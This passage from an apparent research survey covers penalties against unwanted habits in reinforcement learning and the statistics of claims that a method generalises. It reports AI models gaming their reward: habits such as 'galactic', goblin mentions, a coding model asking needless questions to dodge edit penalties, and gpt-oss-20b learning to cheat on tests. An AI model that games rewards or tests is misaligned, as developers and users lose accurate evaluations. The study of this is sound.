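Baldo and colleagues trained one model to reply to patients as a counsellor and another to write stories, each with and without the penalties. They judged quality with separate benchmarks.

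| Training | Counselling, best and final score | Stories, best and final score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalised models scored lower with the reward model but better on the benchmarks. Even their final versions beat the unpenalised models' best versions, so stopping training without penalties early would not have matched them.

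The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the main counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the penalised model. But with Kimi K3 as the scorer, the gap in final scores was slightly larger, at 4.06 against 3.54. The comparison still uses only one run of each kind per task.

Penalties made the 20 listed behaviours rarer but did not eliminate them all. More than 90% of the unpenalised counsellor's replies showed at least one of them. The average was over four per reply, compared with fewer than two for the penalised model. Rare behaviours disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. Many are harmless in a single reply and become a fault only through repetition, so removing them entirely may not be desirable. The method also can't prevent a habit from starting, because it can detect a habit only after it has appeared in several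 responses.

### Penalties in a commercial coding model

Developers of commercial models also add penalties as problems appear. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of tools, such as making a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. The developers watched for new habits during training and occasionally added rewards to correct them. For example, the model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another point it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

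Cursor also penalises effort, with a penalty that grows more slowly as a task goes on:

[(1 + kx)¹⁻q − 1] / [k(1 − q)].

Here 1 − q is the exponent of the first bracket, and x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, each with its own weight. The settings k and q determine how quickly the curve flattens. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, and so does raising it from 8 to 15. The same amount of extra work is therefore penalised more on an easy task than on a long one, where a penalty that grew at a constant rate might make the model give up too soon. According to Cursor, such penalties led the model to learn efficient habits, such as calling several tools at once. Cursor's account is evidence that developers use such penalties, but it doesn't report how often the penalised behaviours occurred before and after, so it's unclear how well the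 penalties work.

### Does removing one behaviour change others?

Penalising one behaviour can make another more attractive. Part of the reward for Composer, a coding model, depended on the edits it made, and bad edits lowered the reward. Jackson and colleagues found that the model began to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if the developers hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

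Correcting one set of faults can also allow others to develop. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model with about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a good reply with one that showed a behaviour on their list. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons. When they trained a counsellor on it without penalties, quality again rose and then fell. A further run with Dynalize found bad habits that were mostly different from those on the first list.

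A reward can affect behaviour in situations where it was never applied. In 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often as other responses did.

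The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI believes that the habit carried over and that later training reinforced it, because developers reused some of the model's own answers as examples. The company retired the nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and mentioned the creatures even more than its predecessor, so the developers added an instruction to its coding version to suppress the mentions.

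Researchers worry more that cheating will spread. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that models can progress from simple forms of reward hacking to complex ones (Denison and others, 2024) and that reward hacking can lead to misbehaviour well beyond the original task (MacDiarmid and others, 2025). Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a general strategy of looking for the easiest way to satisfy its evaluator. If so, preventing one form of cheating early could prevent others. A penalty that only makes cheating rarer might not have the same benefit, since the model may still learn the strategy from the cheating that earns a reward.

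Cheating learned in training spreads to some tasks more than others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. On other programming problems that could be passed only by cheating, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on larger software tasks and on short written tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by how many grateful phrases it contained.

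Versions of the model trained beforehand to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat on code, even when part of their training continued to reward following the rules. But they cheated less on the short written tasks than the original model did after the same coding training. If the effects of penalties also carry over unevenly from one kind of task to another, a model that has stopped cheating on code may still cheat in its writing, and developers would have to test for both.

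## What does success in several domains show about generality?

Success on one task is weak evidence about another, so researchers often test a method in several domains. Carmel and Katz, for example, write that success with three very different systems "showcases the wide applicability of our approach". Whether such success shows wide applicability depends on what has to work in a new domain.

### Four meanings of "it works across domains"

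The weakest claim is that a *rebuilt procedure* works, meaning one whose parts researchers rebuild for each domain. To protect the flowerbed, an engineer labels bad steps, trains a classifier and searches for a penalty weight. A team working on traffic lights does the same with its own labels, classifier and weight.

A claim of *fixed settings* is stronger because it means the weight and other settings chosen in one domain also work in the next. This matters to users, who often have no hidden score they could use to find the best setting.

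A *transferred penalty* uses the same detector in a new domain, so a classifier trained on crushed flowers would also have to recognise damage to a vegetable patch. *Spillover* occurs between behaviours rather than domains. For example, a robot penalised only for crushing flowers would also stop knocking over bins.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A classifier might recognise damage in every garden but still need a new weight in each, perhaps because the detours differ in length.

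### Which claims have researchers tested?

| Claim | Study | Domains | Adapted for each domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt procedure | Carmel and Katz | 3 | Labels, grammar, tree, reward modifier | Undesirable actions fell by about 60%, 89% and 93% |
| Rebuilt procedure | Gajcin and colleagues | 3 | Marking rule, explanations, penalty weight | Two clear successes; in highway driving, lane changes fell but the effect on driving is unclear |
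| Rebuilt procedure | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | 4 | Original reward, reference policy, number of comparisons | Beat the reference policy in all 4 |
| Rebuilt procedure | Laidlaw and colleagues | 5 | Reference policy, penalty strength | Best variant beat the reference policy in all 5 |
| Rebuilt procedure | Krakovna and colleagues, future tasks | 5 gridworlds | Penalty weight | Exact version avoided every fault in 4; the fifth was too large to compute |
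| Rebuilt procedure | Wong and colleagues | 3 | Detector, threshold, training problems | Best designs reduced misbehaviour in all 3, sometimes at a cost |
| Fixed settings | Tessler and colleagues, fixed penalties | 6 robots | Nothing | No weight tested suited every robot |
| Fixed settings | Turner and colleagues, gridworlds | 5 | Nothing | Passed all 5 with a perfect model of the environment, 4 when learning by trial and error |
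| Fixed settings | Turner and colleagues, SafeLife | 4 tasks in one game | Training schedule | Fewer side effects in all 4, lower reward in 1 |
| Mostly fixed settings | Kim and colleagues | 7 robots | One reward weight, some limits | All 7 walked within their limits |
| Transferred penalty | Hendrycks and colleagues | 25 text games | Nothing in the judge | Less immoral behaviour overall, but the judge changed the choice of action, not the reward |
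| Transferred penalty | Wong and colleagues, general probe | 1 | Nothing in the probe | Most coding runs still ended in cheating or a collapse in correct answers |
| Spillover | Baldo and colleagues | 1 | Reward model retrained against listed habits | Mostly different bad habits appeared |

Most of the evidence is for procedures that researchers rebuilt for each domain. The successes with fixed settings come from families of similar environments, such as gridworlds or walking robots. The general probe is the only detector in the table that researchers trained on other data and then used to change a reward, and it mostly failed.

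Carmel and Katz could not have transferred their trees between domains, because Aurora's tree uses ratios of network packets and Snake has no packets. Their grammar swap didn't test transfer either, since they still trained each tree on labels from its own domain.

Difficulty can also vary within a domain. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulator with eight robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Agents trained with costs subtracted from the reward stayed within the safety limit in seven tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. Agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier did so in seven, eight and eight tasks, but earned low rewards. Testing only at the easiest level would have made the two methods look equally safe.

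### How much do three successes prove?

If a method works in a share *p* of all domains and researchers test it in three domains drawn at random, the chance that it succeeds in all three is *p*³. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 37%, so three successes in three domains give a 95% lower confidence bound on *p* of about 37%. For *n* successes in *n* domains, the bound is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*.

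| Domains tested | Lower bound if all succeed | Lower bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 25 | 89% | 82% |

Three successes are also compatible with a method that always works, but they don't rule out one that fails in half of all domains. Researchers would need 29 successes without a failure to put the bound above 90%. In a small study, a single doubtful result can change the bound considerably. If highway driving counts as a failure for Gajcin and colleagues, their bound falls from 37% to 14%.

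Repeating the training in the same domains doesn't help with this problem. A hundred runs in each of three domains would show precisely what happens in those three, but the bound would still be 37%.

### Why even these bounds are generous

The calculation assumes that domains are drawn at random, but nobody has a list of all domains to draw from, and researchers tend to choose ones with a convenient simulator and a known fault. They also reuse each other's domains. Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, Liu and colleagues tested the same five, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested four of them, so the 14 sets of results cover only five environments.

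Tuning the penalty in each domain raises the apparent success rate further. If a useless penalty looks successful by luck in 20% of comparisons, it has a 0.8% chance of looking successful in all three domains. If researchers try five weights in each domain and keep the best, and the results for each weight are independent, the chance rises to 67% per domain and 30% for all three. Luck is a poor explanation for the large falls in misbehaviour that Carmel and Katz found, because undesirable actions became rarer as the penalty became harsher. It is a better explanation for small gains in task reward at the best setting.

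*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to develop new learning algorithms, shows how keeping the best result inflates scores. It selected the highest-scoring program for each task and then reran it. Seven of the nine programs scored lower the second time, by up to 0.071 on the paper's fitness scale. The drops were small, but they came from selection alone, since the programs hadn't changed.

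Selective publication can also make a method look more general than it is. If 24 teams each take a method that works in half of all domains and test it in three, about three teams will succeed in all three domains. If only those teams publish, readers will see nine successes and no failures.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Even within one domain, a reward can stop working for the same task when the learning algorithm or its settings change, as Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 22 had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward function.

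In the test task, an agent has 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the agents' total scores over training. They then changed a setting and ranked them again. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 functions that experts had written. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

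| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A reward function that did well in one setting was hardly more likely than any other to do well in another. For example, one function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 repeat runs, agents trained on it scored about 94,300 on average with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 12,600 with 0.99.

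The most extreme differences were partly luck. Another function first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 138,900 and 15,000, so the gap shrank by nearly half but remained large. The scores also cover all of training, so a low score may mean that the agent learned slowly rather than ended up with a bad policy.

Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning then had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The right policy was optimal under 83% of the final reward functions when food and water were close together, but under only 47% when the two were in opposite corners. So about 37% of the experts had written a reward that failed when only the layout changed. One of these functions gave a reward of 0.5 whenever the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so when the food was far away, the agent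 did best by staying at the water.

Most of the experts rated how good each state was on its own and paid little attention to how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions.

They also looked for overfitting, where an expert chose a reward function that suited one algorithm over one that worked better with others. Of the 22 experts who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a function that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is lenient because each rejected function had three chances to outperform the submitted one.

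The study covers one small domain, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, and measures task performance rather than misbehaviour. But a penalty weight is part of a reward function, so researchers who tune it with one algorithm can't assume that it will suit another, even in the same domain. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and another to help a particular algorithm learn.

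### How many runs does a comparison need?

Training the same agent twice with different random seeds can give quite different results. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each method:

n ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the methods. With this many runs, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies the calculation to its own measured variation. It arrives at about 16 runs per method for a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

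A typical claim about a penalty is that it reduced misbehaviour without lowering reward. Three to five runs can be enough to show the first part, since detecting a fall in misbehaviour twice as large as the standard deviation takes only about four runs. They are far too few to show the second. If the rewards of the Snake agents had a standard deviation of 5% between runs, Carmel and Katz would have needed about 175 agents per setting, not four, to detect a 1.5% loss reliably.

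Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each of their easiest tasks to measure the uncertainty in its average score. The 95% margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest of these tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 runs because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree so closely that they gave a smaller margin than all 20 did.

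When runs either succeed or fail completely, a small sample can be especially misleading. One program in *RLDISCOVER* scored −178.6 on Mountain Car over three runs, two of which failed. Over ten runs, it averaged −144.9 and solved the task eight times.

Comparing algorithms can require many more runs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing average scores from five runs per game on an Atari benchmark gives a false positive more than half the time. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of runs per algorithm in each environment.

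*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) distinguishes variation between training runs, variation between test maps and randomness in the evaluation itself. Researchers reduce the first with more training runs, the second with more maps and the third with more evaluation episodes, so adding runs is not always the right remedy.

### How many environments, and which ones?

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied how much a result depends on the choice of test problems. They trained ten algorithms that learn from recorded data and compared them on 57 datasets for tasks such as moving robots. They then drew thousands of subsets of these datasets and checked whether the same algorithm still came first.

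| Datasets in the smaller set | Share with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | About 10% |

A search through the smaller sets found one set of 10 datasets and two sets of 12 that each put a different algorithm clearly in first place. A team that chose its datasets after seeing the results could therefore make any of the three look best. These experiments compare algorithms that learn from fixed data, so the percentages may not apply to penalties, but most studies of penalties use far fewer than ten domains.

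Results varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Tomilin and colleagues report that lowering one general setting of PPO from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three safety methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a method that had been ahead of them. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises tuning in each environment for this reason and calls for benchmarks that show clearly how general and reliable an algorithm is.

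An algorithm's results can differ even between two versions of the same problem. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested algorithms on two popular simulations of a one-legged hopping robot, with 30 runs each. One algorithm, SAC, solved the first version but did poorly on the second. Two algorithms that learn a model of the environment did at least as well as SAC on the first version but earned no reward on the second. The versions differ in the robot's joints, the scale of the reward and whether a fall ends the episode. The researchers also tested the first version without the rule about falls and found that the rule didn't explain the gap.

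Voelcker and colleagues conclude that researchers lack a shared language to describe what a benchmark represents. The label "legged robot" doesn't describe the feature that determines whether an algorithm works, and the same may be true of "traffic" or "insulin".

Adding environments without a reason can therefore be wasteful. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises researchers to choose each environment deliberately, and warns that a collection may not measure what they think it does. In one example it cites, researchers focused on Atari games considered hard to explore, and so missed that simple random exploration did better than a more elaborate method across the full set of games.

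### Why success in unlike domains still counts

Success in unlike domains can be strong evidence against explanations that depend on one of them. Suppose a penalty works in Aurora, and two explanations are equally likely. Either the penalty works for a general reason and would succeed in 90% of new domains, or it relies on a quirk of network data and would succeed in only 20% of domains without such data. If it then succeeds with traffic lights and Snake, the odds favour the general reason by 0.9²/0.2², or about 20 to 1. If success in other networks were equally likely under both explanations, success in two more networks would have left the odds at 1 to 1.

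By this standard, the four environments used to test reward repair are usefully varied. They range from a gridworld with 100 steps per episode to an insulin simulation with 5,760, and some have a few discrete actions while others have continuous ones. A fault in one simulator could hardly explain success in all four.

Domains that look different may share the feature that determines whether the method works. In Aurora, traffic and Snake, the misbehaviour mostly earned the agent no reward. We would therefore expect all three successes even if the method works only on unrewarded misbehaviour, and a fourth domain where misbehaviour goes unrewarded would not test this explanation.

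A mechanism that predicts failures would provide better evidence of generality than further successes. A fourth success would only raise the lower bound from 37% to 47%. Carmel and Katz multiply the reward for a flagged step, so their penalty should disappear when that reward is zero. An experimenter could test this by delaying all the rewards at the traffic junction until the end of the episode and training two agents, one with the multiplier and one with a fixed amount subtracted for each flagged action. If the multiplier failed and the subtraction worked, engineers would know to check untested domains for flagged steps with zero reward.

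Wong and colleagues' coding task provides some evidence of this kind. The arithmetic for the task implies that low-weight penalties should fail for a model that solves few problems honestly, and they did fail. But the calculation explains a result that was already known, and a prediction made before the experiment would be stronger evidence.

### A test that would tell the claims apart

People who did not develop the method should choose the domains and publish the list before anyone trains an agent. A list of ten could contain five where the misbehaviour raises the original return and five where it lowers that return. The developers could practise on other domains but not on these.

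The developers would then freeze their settings: how many examples the expert labels, how the penalty weight follows from the rewards, how confident the detector must be and how long training lasts. In each domain, they would compare four kinds of agent:

- one trained on the original reward;
- one with a simple fixed penalty;
- one with a detector rebuilt from new labels under the frozen settings;
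- one with a detector carried over from a practice domain, wherever its inputs exist.

The agent with the rebuilt detector would test whether the procedure works without new tuning. If the procedure failed, the developers could tune it and report that result separately, as evidence for the weaker claim that it works with tuning. The agent with the old detector would test whether the detector transfers to a new domain. The fixed penalty would show whether the learned detector adds anything.

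Independent raters would watch recordings without knowing which agent made them or what the penalty covered. They would count instances of the targeted behaviour and note anything else they objected to, which would reveal spillover or new faults. Several raters should judge each recording, because two raters agreed poorly about naturalness in the study of iterative reward design.

The team would also have to define success in advance, for example by requiring half as many bad actions per episode and a loss of less than 5% in task performance. If performance varied by 5% between runs, detecting a loss of that size would take about 16 runs per agent, or 640 for the whole test. That is practical in a fast simulator. Tomilin and colleagues completed hundreds of runs on a single graphics processor in two weeks, and estimate that an older simulator would have needed close to a year. The same number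 of runs with large language models would take far more computation.

Ten successes would put the lower bound on the success rate at 74% for domains like those on the list. Failures could be just as useful if they followed a pattern. If the method failed only where misbehaviour increased reward, engineers could estimate that increase in a new domain and decide whether to use the method there.
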